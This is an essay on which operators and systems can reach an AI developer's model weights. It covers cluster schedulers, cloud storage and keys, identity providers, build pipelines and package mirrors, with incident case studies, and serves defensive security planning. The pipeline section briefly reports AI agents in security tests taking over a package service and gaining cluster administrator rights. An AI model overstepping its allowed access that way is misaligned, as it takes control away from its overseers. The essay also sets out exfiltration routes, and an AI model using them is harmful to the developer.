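In Slurm, a controller keeps the queue and sends jobs to a program on each node, which launches them. That program normally runs as root because it has to start each job as the user who submitted it. The file system's ordinary permissions then determine which checkpoints the job can read. The controller's configuration can also name scripts for the nodes to run as root before or after each job, so whoever controls that configuration has root on every node.

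Slurm's components have traditionally relied on MUNGE, a service that authenticates users with a secret key shared by every machine in the cluster. Anyone who holds the key can impersonate any user, and root on any node can read it. Newer versions of Slurm offer a replacement for MUNGE, but it also uses a shared key. Root on one Slurm node is therefore much closer to control of the cluster than it is in Kubernetes, which gives each kubelet a separate identity and limits it to its own pods. A reserved pool of nodes is also a weaker boundary in Slurm for this reason. A developer who wants a firm boundary in Slurm should run sensitive jobs on a separate cluster with its own key.

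Slurm also has two staff roles, operator and administrator, and usually only the administrator belongs in the highest tier. An operator can change users, accounts and limits, reserve nodes and appoint other operators. Jobs still run as the user who submitted them, so the role doesn't give an operator access to other people's files, except where a company uses Slurm accounts to decide who can reach sensitive nodes. An administrator can change anything the controller manages, as if logged in as root or as Slurm's own account.

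Ray, an open-source system that spreads Python programs over many machines, has almost no internal roles to classify. A head node coordinates the work and accepts jobs, and the other nodes run the code they receive. Ray's developers say it is designed for a safe network and trusted code, and they advise users who need to isolate workloads to do so outside Ray, by running them on separate clusters.

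By default, anyone who can reach the head node's interfaces can run code with all the access the Ray cluster has. Since late 2025, Ray has been able to require a shared token, which blocks people who don't have it but doesn't distinguish between those who do. If a Ray cluster can read a checkpoint, everyone who can submit work to it can read the weights. Where Ray runs inside Kubernetes pods, the pods' service account and network rules determine what else these users can reach.

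### Management layers and agents on every node

Many companies add a layer that makes a cluster easier for researchers to use. One such layer, NVIDIA's Run:ai, divides accelerators among projects and departments. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, one set of Run:ai roles covers several clusters, and Run:ai automatically maps its predefined roles to Kubernetes roles. NVIDIA also recommends that the Kubernetes API server validate login tokens through Run:ai's identity service.

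That arrangement is convenient, but it lets anyone who controls the identity service impersonate any user it authenticates on each of those clusters. The service and its administrators belong at the highest tier if even one of the clusters handles sensitive weights. If a company had separated its clusters by the sensitivity of their models, managing them all from one Run:ai installation would also undo that separation.

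Run:ai can also reduce risk. Its policies apply however a user submits a job, and they can force containers to run without root. By default, though, workloads can mount directories from the node's file system. NVIDIA shows how to write a policy that forbids this, and advises read-only access where a project needs such a directory.

Software below the scheduler has a similar reach. An accelerator's driver runs inside the node's operating system with full privileges, and so do some of the programs that install drivers and make the chips available to pods. This software runs on every node with accelerators, so anyone who can change it has root on all of those nodes. A company needs the driver, but it can limit who approves new versions and put those approvers in the same tier as the node administrators.

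Monitoring agents are a better place to cut permissions, because most of them have far more power than they use. An agent that collects measurements from kubelets has long needed the general nodes/proxy permission, which also lets it run commands in any container on the node. Kubernetes (2026) calls this permission "effectively a node-level superuser capability". Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* adds that even the form that looks read-only is not. An outside company may supply or update such an agent.

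Kubernetes has included narrower permissions for measurements, logs and health checks as a standard feature since version 1.36, released in April 2026. Upgrading does not by itself remove the danger, because the kubelet still accepts the old permission to avoid breaking existing tools, and dozens of widely used installation packages grant it by default. An administrator has to find each agent that has the old permission, grant it the narrower ones and remove the old one.

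### When a cloud provider runs the control plane

A developer that runs its own cluster has to guard the API server, etcd and its backups, and all the certificates that connect them. On a managed service, the provider does much of this. Microsoft's *Restrict access to etcd* applies only to clusters that customers run themselves, because cloud-managed services already restrict access to the database. The developer's own staff then have several fewer highest-tier systems to guard and many fewer chances to make a mistake.

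The power goes instead to the provider's staff, who operate the control plane and the physical machines, and to the developer's cloud administrators. On Google's service, permissions in the cloud account determine who can interact with clusters and nodes, so an administrator who can change those permissions can gain access to a cluster without already having a role in it. A list of highest-tier staff based on Kubernetes roles would omit this administrator.

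Google Cloud divides responsibilities by layer. It owns the infrastructure, but a customer running its own model has security duties at every layer, including protecting the weights. Google asks the customer to log all access to model files and to limit that access to particular service accounts and people with a documented need. It also asks the customer to strictly limit shell access to containers, remote logins to nodes and node-level debugging. The customer makes all these decisions even when the control plane is managed, and they matter most for node root.

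Google Cloud offers GKE Hypercluster for customers with strict requirements, and says it provides cryptographic proof that even Google can't inspect a tenant's data. Without something like this, the developer has to include the provider in its graph. I expect a managed service to be safer against criminals and careless configuration for most companies, since few can run etcd better than a large cloud provider. But it also adds provider staff whom the developer can't vet or supervise, and whom a state might recruit or hack.

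### How often clusters grant too much

Liu and colleagues examined 192 open-source projects, of which 150 configure containers. To build the sample, they added 102 repositories from GitHub to two earlier collections, leaving out abandoned projects and those with fewer than 20 stars. They looked for settings on Linux capabilities, the separate units into which Linux divides the powers of root. They found none in 112 of the 150 projects (74.67%), so those projects' containers get whatever capabilities the container software grants by default. Only 29 projects (19.33%) followed the recommended practice of dropping every capability and adding back the ones a program needs.

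The default set of capabilities is far smaller than root's, so these numbers don't mean that three-quarters of projects hand out node root. The count is generous to the projects, though, because a project passed if just one of its configuration files had the setting. Liu and colleagues also built a tool that works out which capabilities a program needs, and on ten projects it removed an average of 55% of the capabilities granted. The sample is small, and all ten projects were written in the same programming language, but the result suggests that many of the granted capabilities are unnecessary.

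Cesarano and Natella studied the API server's side of the problem. They matched 49 known Kubernetes vulnerabilities, recorded between 2016 and 2023, to the code that contained them, then ran 6,580 of the project's tests to see which parts of the code ordinary use would reach. Only 29 tests, under 0.5%, reached vulnerable code. Excluding storage tests, which make up most of the total, the figure is 21 out of 960, or about 2%.

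Cesarano and Natella's tool rejects any request that uses a feature the application doesn't need. They report that it blocked every attack they tried and reduced the exposed part of the interface by 35% on average compared with role-based access control alone, while adding about 50 milliseconds to each management operation. That delay would be negligible for a training job that runs for weeks. Researchers who keep changing how their training jobs are set up would be harder to accommodate, because the tool derives its rules from an application's standard configuration.

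Neither study examined an AI developer's cluster. Public repositories show the settings people start from, which a company with a security team may well tighten. The default permissions of monitoring packages are the more worrying evidence, since companies tend to install those packages unchanged.

### Which operators belong at the highest tier

The assignments below assume a cluster that handles the developer's most sensitive weights.

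| Role | Assignment | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the API server, etcd or its backups | Highest tier | For backups only, encryption with a key held elsewhere |
| Anyone who can grant roles, impersonate users or read Secrets across the cluster | Highest tier | Limiting the right to namespaces without sensitive jobs |
| Owners of admission programs that can alter pods, or of a login service the cluster trusts | Highest tier | Excluding the sensitive namespace or cluster from their reach |
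| Slurm administrators and holders of its shared key | Highest tier | A separate cluster and key for sensitive jobs |
| Root on nodes that run sensitive jobs, including control of drivers and privileged agents | Highest tier | Timed access, or access only to emptied nodes |
| People who can create workloads beside the sensitive jobs, or submit to their Ray cluster | Weight-reading access without administrative power | A separate namespace or Ray cluster |
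| Monitoring staff | Lower tier | They move up if their agents keep the general node permission |
| Slurm operators and staff who manage queues | Lower tier | They move up if queue membership opens access to weights |

Root on a node is the hardest of these privileges to restrict, because machines break and someone has to repair them. Much of that work can wait until the scheduler has moved all jobs off the node. An emptied Kubernetes node has no current job credentials, and its kubelet can't fetch credentials for jobs on other nodes. An emptied Slurm node still has the shared key, which staff should remove before giving a repair technician root.

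Some faults need an administrator on a live node. But even if every unexpected interruption of Meta's Llama 3 run had required someone with root, that would have meant only about eight requests a day for temporary access, each subject to a second person's approval.

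## Where do checkpoint storage, encryption keys and identity systems belong?

Root access on a training node exposes the weights because the jobs on that node have permission to read them. The storage system, the key service and the identity system determine which jobs have that permission. A developer can keep storage staff and key managers out of the highest tier by separating their duties so that neither group can get a readable checkpoint alone. This doesn't work for the people who run the identity system, because they can log in as someone with access to both the stored checkpoints and the keys.

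### Fetching, granting and decrypting

Someone may be able to fetch a stored checkpoint, change who may fetch it, or decrypt it, and can have any of these powers without the others. Each encryption key also has administrators, who decide who may use it. If the key has its own permissions, a person can get the weights by meeting both halves of this condition:

(can fetch the file, or can grant that right) and (can use the key, or can grant that right)

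Cloud object storage keeps files in buckets, and a bucket policy sets who can do what with the files. The AWS guide *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* divides the work among three roles, so a mistake by one team doesn't expose the data. The bucket administrator manages the bucket and its policy but can't open the files. The key administrator decides who can use the key but can't decrypt anything with it. The role for programs can read and write files and use the key but can't change any permissions.

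The guide's example contains such a mistake. Its rule against opening files lists the bucket but not the files inside it, so S3 would not apply the rule to them. The bucket administrator has no right to use the encryption key, so they still couldn't read a checkpoint, but they could delete every checkpoint in the bucket.

Bucket administrators can also weaken the protection of future checkpoints if training jobs rely on the bucket's default key. They can switch the default to a key that Amazon manages, which would let anyone allowed to fetch the new files read them. Jobs that name the right key in every request avoid this.

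Google's storage service doesn't separate readers this way. A customer can supply its own key, but according to Google Cloud, the storage service's own account decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it. The customer can cut off all readers at once by disabling the key. But anyone who can grant read access to the bucket can get the weights without anyone else's help, unless the developer encrypts checkpoints before uploading them.

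The administrator of a whole cloud account can usually get past the division on Amazon too. In the AWS guide, this administrator can read the files by starting a machine with the programs' role and logging on to it. Large companies group many accounts under one organisation, whose administrators can normally give themselves control of any account in it. These organisation administrators belong in the highest tier, even if they mostly combine the accounts' bills.

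Training clusters often use a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read at once. By default, Lustre's servers accept the user identity sent by a client machine without verifying it, and they give root on that machine root access to the files. Root on one node can therefore read any checkpoint in the part of the file system that the node can mount, even if no job on the node has ever used that checkpoint.

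Lustre can treat root on a client machine as an ordinary user, but it is better to sort client machines into groups and confine each group to its own directories. An evaluation node then cannot reach training checkpoints, even if someone with root access to it impersonates another user. The servers should also require each machine to prove its identity with a key, because otherwise they identify it only by its network address.

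| Who | Can fetch the file | Can change who may fetch it | Can decrypt it | Can get the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket administrator on Amazon, with a separate key team | Only if the rule against it is faulty | Yes | No | No |
| Key administrator on Amazon | No | No | Can only let others do it | No |
| Bucket administrator on Google | Yes, by granting the right | Yes | The storage service does it | Yes |
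| Administrator of the cloud account or organisation | Yes, by using the programs' role | Yes | Yes, in the same way | Yes |
| Root on a Lustre client with default settings | Yes | Yes | The servers do it | Yes |
| Job with permission to load the checkpoint | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Why encryption doesn't stop an authorised job

A key service is built to handle keys, not large files. Google's accepts at most 64 kibibytes at a time, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, which is far too little for a checkpoint. Cloud storage therefore uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a master key encrypts that key. AWS describes what happens when a program saves a file:

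1. The storage service asks the key service for a new data key.
2. The key service creates one, encrypts a copy of it with the master key, and sends back both versions.
3. The storage service encrypts the file with the plain data key, then erases that key from memory.
4. It stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted file.

What ends up in storage is therefore

Encrypt(data key, checkpoint) and Encrypt(master key, data key)

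To read the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to the key service. If the requester is allowed to use the master key, the key service returns the plain data key, and the storage service decrypts the file and delivers it. AWS notes that the master key never leaves the key service's protected hardware unencrypted. A thief who takes a disk or copies a whole bucket therefore can't read the files.

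An authorised job receives the decrypted checkpoint. On Amazon's cloud, giving a role to a machine lets every program on it use that role. Anyone who can run a program on that machine can therefore read the checkpoint as the job does, and the key service's log will show an ordinary request.

A job that only writes checkpoints may still need permission to decrypt, because large files have to be uploaded in parts and AWS requires permission to both encrypt and decrypt for such uploads. To keep the job from reading checkpoints back, a developer has to withhold permission to fetch the files.

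When developers encrypt files in their own software, the key service gives the job the data key, as AWS's *Generate data keys* explains. If someone keeps that key, cancelling the job's permission later won't stop them from decrypting the file.

The key service's log can also omit which checkpoint someone read. Amazon offers a setting that reuses one intermediate key for a whole bucket and cuts the cost of key requests by up to 99%. With this setting, the log identifies the bucket but not the file, so the developer also needs the storage service's access log.

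If a developer uses a cloud provider's default encryption, the provider generates and manages the keys, as Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes for its own service. Default encryption protects the data on stolen disks, but it doesn't create a separate team to manage the keys.

Key administrators need strict controls even if they can't read the checkpoints, because destroying a master key makes every checkpoint encrypted under it permanently unreadable. A developer that considers sabotage a serious risk should require two people to destroy a master key. At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key. A recovery system is another route to the weights, but without one, the company could lose its model by losing a single key.

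### Releasing keys only to approved jobs and machines

A developer can make the key service require more than a valid identity before it releases a key, such as a second person's approval for a particular job to use a particular model. The approval should last for the whole run, including automatic restarts. Each model also needs its own master key, or approval for an old model could open the newest one. Approval reduces the number of jobs that can decrypt the weights, but whoever controls an approved job still gets them.

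Another option is to release the key only to a machine that can prove what software it is running, which relies on confidential computing. In outline it works like this:

1. The machine's processor sets up a protected area of memory and computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there.
2. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and a public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected area.
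3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the data key so that only the protected area can open it.

Root on that machine can then copy the encrypted checkpoint but can't decrypt it. RAND recommends a strict version of this at SL4, in which the protected area generates the key for the weights and never releases it. The protected area runs only signed, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

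These conditions matter because a machine can prove that it is running approved software even if that software lets an administrator log in and copy the memory. RAND also warned in 2024 that the protection then available for graphics processors didn't cover physical attacks. Google Cloud now offers confidential machines with graphics processors and with its own AI chips, so the hardware is easier to get than when RAND wrote.

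The method suits a deployed model, whose software changes on a schedule. Research code may change several times a day, so someone would have to either audit each version or approve software that runs any code a researcher gives it, which would let that code read the weights again. Anyone who can add software to the approved list on their own belongs in the highest tier, because they can approve a program that copies the weights out.

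### Copies outside the main store

The people with access to a model include everyone who can read any copy of it. If 40 people can read the original checkpoint but 400 can open a folder containing a converted version, at least 400 people have access to the model. RAND similarly notes that otherwise thorough security can fail to prevent theft if one copy is less secure.

Routine maintenance also creates copies of checkpoints. A snapshot records a file system at one moment, so a checkpoint that researchers delete today may survive in last week's snapshot. Someone who can restore that snapshot to a new disk may be able to read the checkpoint without having permission to read the original file. Backups last even longer, and a separate team often runs them.

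Amazon and Google both require a storage key to be in the same location as the data, so a replica in another region has its own key permissions. Tightening the rules in one region may leave the other unchanged. Replacing a key on Google affects only new files, and old checkpoints stay under the old key version until someone rewrites them.

Jobs can also leave copies of model weights behind. A job may cache a checkpoint on the node's own disk to start faster, and the cache can remain after the job ends. Before giving a technician root to repair the node, staff should therefore erase any remaining cache as well as move all jobs off. Crash dumps, which record a failed program's memory for debugging, may also contain any weights the program had loaded.

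Researchers and engineers convert models into smaller versions by quantising them, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per weight, the largest *K2-Horizon* model would shrink from 750 gigabytes to about 188. RAND says that 4-bit versions perform decently, and that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quantised copy therefore needs the same protection as the original, but the job that makes it may save it in an ordinary project folder under a different key.

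At SL2, RAND accepts that a company may have lost track of some copies of its model weights, provided it either prevents copies that break the storage rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, RAND wants the weights kept in a few centrally managed locations, with no extra copies made by employees. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve any new full copy.

Encryption makes it easier to dispose of an old model. If every snapshot, replica and backup uses keys that protect nothing else, destroying those keys makes all the copies unreadable at once. Unencrypted copies in caches or crash dumps remain readable, as does a converted version encrypted under another key. Google won't let a customer destroy a key while a file that depends on it is under a locked retention period, so retention rules for backups can delay disposal.

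### Systems that can act as anyone

Storage and key services both rely on an identity system to identify requesters, so the identity provider could reach the weights in the ten-asset example. Several supporting systems can also reach the weights.

If directory synchronisation copies accounts and group memberships from the office directory to the research directory, someone who controls the office directory can gain access to checkpoints by adding an account to the group that can read them and waiting for the next update. Someone who controls the synchronisation server can make the same change directly, so the office directory and the synchronisation server both belong in the highest tier for the weights.

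A federation signing key lets one organisation's services accept logins from an identity provider elsewhere. The provider checks the user's password and second factor, then issues a token with the user's name and signs it with a private key. The service checks the signature but usually doesn't contact the provider. Anyone with the private key can therefore create a token for any user without knowing a password, and the provider's log won't show a login.

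Secret stores hold the passwords and access keys that programs use. Google Cloud recommends keeping these secrets outside the cluster, which protects them from someone who gets hold of the cluster's database. But whoever administers the secret store can act as any account whose credentials it contains. The store belongs in the highest tier if even one of those credentials lets its holder read checkpoints or change who can read them.

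Google Cloud also recommends replacing stored credentials with short-lived ones that a program gets by proving which cluster account it runs under. This leaves fewer secrets to steal but makes the cluster's signing key more important to protect. Anyone who stole that key could issue tokens for any program in the cluster, including a training job, and outside storage would accept them.

Many companies also have a service that grants employees' access requests and removes the access when it expires. OpenAI has described building one for its research systems. Such a service reduces standing privilege for staff, but its own account needs standing permission to grant any access that employees can request through it. If the service itself checks for approval, an intruder who takes it over can skip that step and grant themselves access to the weights. Having the key service separately check for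 a second person's signature would prevent this, provided the access service can't sign for that person.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 people's accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, linked the group to the Chinese government and traced the whole intrusion to one signing key.

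Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign logins for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes, but Microsoft had started listing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place without properly updating the software that services used to tell them apart. As a result, its business email service accepted tokens signed with either kind of key, and the hackers could use the stolen one to access essentially any account on that service in the world.

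The State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert it had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft initially assumed that the hackers had stolen someone's credentials or taken over a device. Ten days after the State Department's report, Microsoft discovered that the hackers were signing their own tokens.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, which staff had moved from the secure signing system to a debugging system on the corporate network. It later realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. When the inquiry ended, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had stolen the key.

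The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed this partly on missing logs. It recommends that cloud providers record all access to signing keys and keep those records while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward. A key used for seven years would need at least nine years of logs, which is another reason to replace keys often.

The inquiry also recommends replacing signing keys automatically, perhaps every month. This would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, but it offers less protection against someone who steals a current key to get at weights, because a cluster can read a whole checkpoint in seconds. Storm-0558, by comparison, had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. For weights, it matters more to keep signing keys in isolated hardware and limit what each key can open. The inquiry also proposes separate keys for each customer, which here would mean separate keys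 for each cluster.

After hackers broke into its systems in 2009, Google redesigned its logins so that, where possible, it records each token it issues and checks later requests against that record. This can catch forged tokens because they aren't in the record. But the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that this can't protect outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. An AI developer has a similar problem when rented storage accepts tokens from the developer's own identity provider. The developer can at least configure the storage to refuse requests from outside the research network, so that a forged token alone isn't enough to get in.

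### One identity system or two

Office networks have to admit many people who never need access to a model, and the Microsoft case shows the risk. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave an Affirmed engineer a corporate login. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. In 2021 the group captured a login token, used it to enter the corporate network as the engineer, and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this break-in led to the theft of the signing key but has produced no specific evidence of the connection.

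A separate identity system for research would stop an intruder from going directly from an office account to the weights. It needs its own administrators, signing keys and process for resetting lost credentials. It must not copy accounts from the office directory or accept office logins, because either would reconnect the two systems. Researchers also need devices that office administrators can't control.

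Separate identity systems add considerable work and risk. Researchers need two accounts and probably two laptops, and may start moving files between them in ways that nobody monitors. When an employee leaves, someone has to close both accounts. The security team has twice as many identity systems to guard. RAND recommends single sign-on even at SL1, because every extra way of logging in gives attackers another target.

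Microsoft had separate identity systems for consumers and businesses, and it neglected the consumer one, automating key replacement only for businesses. A flaw in how it checked tokens then allowed a stolen key from the older consumer system to be used to access business accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that without this flaw, the theft would not have affected the State Department or any other business customer.

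A small developer that would struggle to run two identity systems well is probably safer with one. For a developer trying to resist state hackers at SL4, a separate identity system for research is worthwhile, provided that research storage and key services accept only tokens signed by that system. The personnel database can close leavers' accounts without undoing this separation if it is allowed to disable research accounts but not to create or restore them. An intruder in the office network could then lock researchers out but couldn't log in as one.

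## Why do build pipelines and package mirrors matter as much as the cluster?

Well-guarded logins and keys can stop an intruder from starting a training job as a researcher, but they don't help if the intruder can change the program that the researcher's job runs. The program has all of the job's permissions, whoever wrote it. If the job can read a checkpoint, so can any outside package the program uses, even one that nobody at the company has reviewed.

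Anyone who decides what code runs on a training node can therefore get the same weights as someone who administers the node. This is why the build runner and the package mirror belonged to the highest tier in the ten-asset example, although neither stored a checkpoint or had permission to read one.

### One change, from commit to running job

Suppose an engineer changes a training program to load data faster. The engineer commits the change to the source repository, which holds the code and its history. After a colleague reviews the change, the engineer merges it into the main branch, the official version of the code.

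A build runner fetches the new code and its external dependencies, builds them into a package, and uploads the package to an artifact repository. A second build combines the package with supporting software into a container image and stores the image in a registry. When someone submits a training job, the cluster can check the image's signature before a node downloads and runs it.

| Stage | Who can change what eventually runs | Main control |
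|---|---|---|
| Commit and review | The author, with a careless or complicit reviewer; repository administrators; staff of the hosting service | Two-person merging |
| Build runner | Authors of the build steps; suppliers of every package used; the runner's administrators | Isolated builds |
| Artifact repository | Its administrators; anyone with an upload credential | A signed record of each build |
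| Image registry | Its administrators; anyone who can replace an image or point its label at another | Requesting images by fingerprint |
| Signature check | Holders of the signing key; owners of the rules; anyone who can use an emergency override | Two-person approval of rule changes |
| Running job | Whoever chooses its settings or can edit the files it loads | Reviewed settings and code |

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, covers most of these threats. It gives the example of a repository administrator who switches off the review rule, adds a change and switches the rule back on. It also describes uploading a bad package directly as the easiest attack. A company gains little from guarding its build runners if many people can upload packages without going through them.

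The last row of the table is a particular problem for research. A signed image may contain only Python and some common libraries, while the job loads the researcher's own code from a shared folder when it starts. The signature check doesn't cover that folder. Google addresses part of this problem in its production systems by requiring review of a job's settings, including its command-line options.

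### What a signature proves

A signed build comes with provenance, a record of how the software came to exist. The process works like this:

1. The build platform records the source repository, the exact version of the code, the build steps and any options.
2. It adds a hash of the finished file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
3. It signs the record with a private key.
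4. Before anyone runs the file, a verifier checks the signature, recalculates the hash, and compares the recorded source and build steps with the expected ones.

The comparison in the last step is easy to leave out. Without it, the verifier would accept a properly signed build of an attacker's own copy of the repository.

SLSA defines separate levels for builds and source code in *Build* and *Source*. *Source* joined the specification in version 1.2, released in November 2025.

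| Level | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the software came to exist | Anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Tampering during the build |
| Build L3 | Builds that can't affect one another or reach the signing key | Flaws in the platform, its administrators, malicious source code |
| Source L1 | Version control | Rewriting the history |
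| Source L2 | A permanent history and a record of who made each change | Harmful changes by one person |
| Source L3 | Automatic enforcement of the organisation's own rules | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Source L4 | Agreement by two trusted people to every change | Collusion and careless review |

SLSA describes forging a build record at Build L3 as beyond "most adversaries". That is good enough for most software companies, but a developer aiming for RAND's SL4 or SL5 is defending against the more capable adversaries who might still be able to forge one.

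A SLSA level also covers only one piece of software, not the packages inside it. A training program at Build L3 can include hundreds of packages that meet no level. SLSA's draft tracks would add levels for how a company takes in outside packages and for detecting tampering with the build machines.

A valid signature proves where software came from, but not that it was written in good faith. If an engineer writes malicious code and a colleague approves it, the build platform will sign the result like any other build.

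In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers took over the build platform of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. SolarWinds then signed the results and sent them out as ordinary updates. It told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed one. Neither reviewing the source code nor checking the signature would have revealed the attack, because the source was clean and the signature was genuine. SLSA's Build L3 makes this kind of attack harder but isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

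### Checking the code before giving it an identity

Many clusters check who is deploying a program but not where the program came from. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* notes that an insider can then skip the official pipeline and deploy something else. An admission rule that accepts only signed container images prevents this. The payments company Block has built such a check for Kubernetes, and doesn't want developers to notice it when they use signed images from approved sources.

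Google's version for Borg, the software that runs its clusters, ties the check to the job's identity. Each service has a policy specifying what code and settings may run under its identity. Borg's controller checks a submitted job against this policy before giving it any credentials. Even employees who are authorised to deploy the service therefore can't use its identity to run a private script. An AI developer could give an identity of this kind permission to read checkpoints.

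Google lets staff override the check in an emergency so that they can restore a broken service. They must give a reason, and the system records the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Google also rechecks running jobs at least once a day. These measures are sensible for an outage, but they come too late to protect weights that a job can read in seconds. It would be safer to require a second person's approval before an emergency job can read checkpoints.

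The company also has to decide whether the cluster should refuse new jobs or accept them unchecked when the checking service fails. Refusing is more secure, but an interrupted training run may sit idle until someone repairs the checker. The pressure to accept unchecked jobs will be strong if thousands of expensive processors are waiting, so the checker needs to be at least as reliable as the scheduler.

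### Two people for every merge

Code review is a form of two-person approval, as Google notes in its guidance on secure systems. SLSA's rule requires approval of the final version, so an author can't get a harmless change approved and then add to it. SLSA (2025) reported that its community had earlier postponed two-party review because members couldn't agree on whether to include it.

SLSA doesn't address collusion, approval without reading, or harmful changes disguised as harmless ones. Adding reviewers makes collusion harder but probably makes each reviewer read less carefully.

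Automated accounts need particular care. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, provided that no single person can influence its identity or code. An engineer who controls a robot that can approve changes can write a change and have the robot approve it.

Stolen accounts cause the same problem. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen GitHub login tokens both to submit and to approve malicious releases of LiteLLM, a package many AI applications use to connect to models. Such a token works after its owner has logged in, so a second login factor may not stop a thief from using it. For code that can reach weights, the reviewer should have to confirm each approval on a separate hardware key.

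### Build runners that hold credentials

Infrastructure pipelines carry an extra risk because they often deploy what they build. Their runners may hold credentials for uploading packages, changing cloud settings or administering a cluster. Cluster administrator credentials expose whatever the cluster's jobs can read. The runners also execute tools written by outsiders, and any of those tools can take the credentials unless the company keeps the tools and credentials separate.

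In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made build step that lists the files a change affects. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that the altered step could expose access keys, login tokens and private keys from the builds that used it. The attackers may have got in through another compromised build step. Cybersecurity Dive put the number of repositories at risk at more than 23,000, but this figure does not measure confirmed thefts.

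A year later, a similar chain reached LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM, its pipeline ran the security scanner Trivy without specifying a fixed version. A compromised copy of Trivy could read credentials the scan didn't need, and attackers used them to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM.

PyPI, the public index that distributes most Python packages, counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions in the two and a half hours before it blocked them (*Incident Report*, 2026). The malware ran on installation and sent credentials to the attackers. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically.

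The number of organisations that lost anything is less clear, because automated builds can download the same package repeatedly. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* gives a number in its title but notes that estimates vary considerably. The length of the attack is also disputed, with figures from about 40 minutes to more than six hours.

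LiteLLM had a new pipeline in use within a week, with isolated environments and better separation of releases, according to its *Security Update* (2026). The project also replaced its long-lived upload credentials with short-lived ones. The attack that Arghire describes came seven months later, in October, and used a different kind of stolen credential. The repairs were still worth making, but a company that installs a package can't assume the project is safe just because it has fixed its last breach.

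Some of these attackers have state backing. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages. Developers should therefore not wait until they have dealt with ordinary criminals before addressing supply chain attacks.

A developer can limit the damage by using two sets of runners. The first tests proposed changes and holds no valuable credentials. The second deploys merged code, uses only fixed versions of outside tools and belongs in the highest tier. The testing runners can stay in a lower tier as long as they can't alter anything that the deployment runners use. A shared cache of partly built software would break that separation, because a malicious test could put tampered files in it that the next deployment would use.

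### The package mirror as a shared dependency

A package mirror lets jobs install software without connecting to the public internet, and gives the company a single place to check what comes in. For example, the mirror can hold back new packages. PyPI suggests ignoring packages less than about three days old, so that security researchers have time to find malware. This delay would have blocked the March LiteLLM releases and malicious versions of another package, telnyx, which were available for under four hours. It would also hold up urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to let those through.

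Administrators of a package mirror can choose what software is installed on every machine that trusts it. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents undergoing security tests had taken over a shared package service in its research environment and then gained administrator rights over a cluster.

Lock files reduce this power. A proper lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Someone who controls the mirror can then withhold a package but can't replace it with a malicious one. In the control graph, this removes the arrow from the mirror to the build runner.

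Hash checking only works if the hashes are trustworthy. If the company creates its lock file after the mirror has started serving a malicious package, the file will contain the malicious package's hash. A researcher who installs a new package in the middle of an experiment usually has no hash to compare. The mirror therefore stays in the highest tier if even one job that reads sensitive weights can install packages without a lock file.

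### Do research repositories belong at the highest tier?

Infrastructure code usually has a few owners and an official version, so requiring two people to merge a change suits it well. But researchers may change an experiment several times a day and run versions they never merge. Google acknowledges that iterative machine learning development doesn't lend itself to human review before deployment. It says it has "alternative controls" but doesn't describe them.

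Google also allows a lighter policy that requires only auditable code, meaning that Google can trace the running program to its source, which it keeps for at least 18 months even if nobody merges it. A similar policy for research code would let researchers work at their usual speed and give investigators something to examine after a theft. But Google generally reserves looser policies for services without access to sensitive data, and research on an unreleased model is highly sensitive as well as hard to review.

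Research repositories arguably belong in the highest tier because their code runs in jobs that can read the weights. This is most worrying for shared libraries. Suppose 60 researchers are allowed to load the newest model, and their jobs always use the latest version of a shared library. If 300 people, including those 60, can change the library without review, any of the other 240 could add code that copies the model the next time one of the 60 runs a job. All 300 would then have a way to get the weights, but the access list would show only 60.

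The case against mandatory review of the main branch is that a researcher who can already load a model gains no new access by changing the code that loads it. That researcher could also still run an unmerged version. Mandatory review would slow research and give colleagues a stream of small experimental changes, which they would probably start approving without reading.

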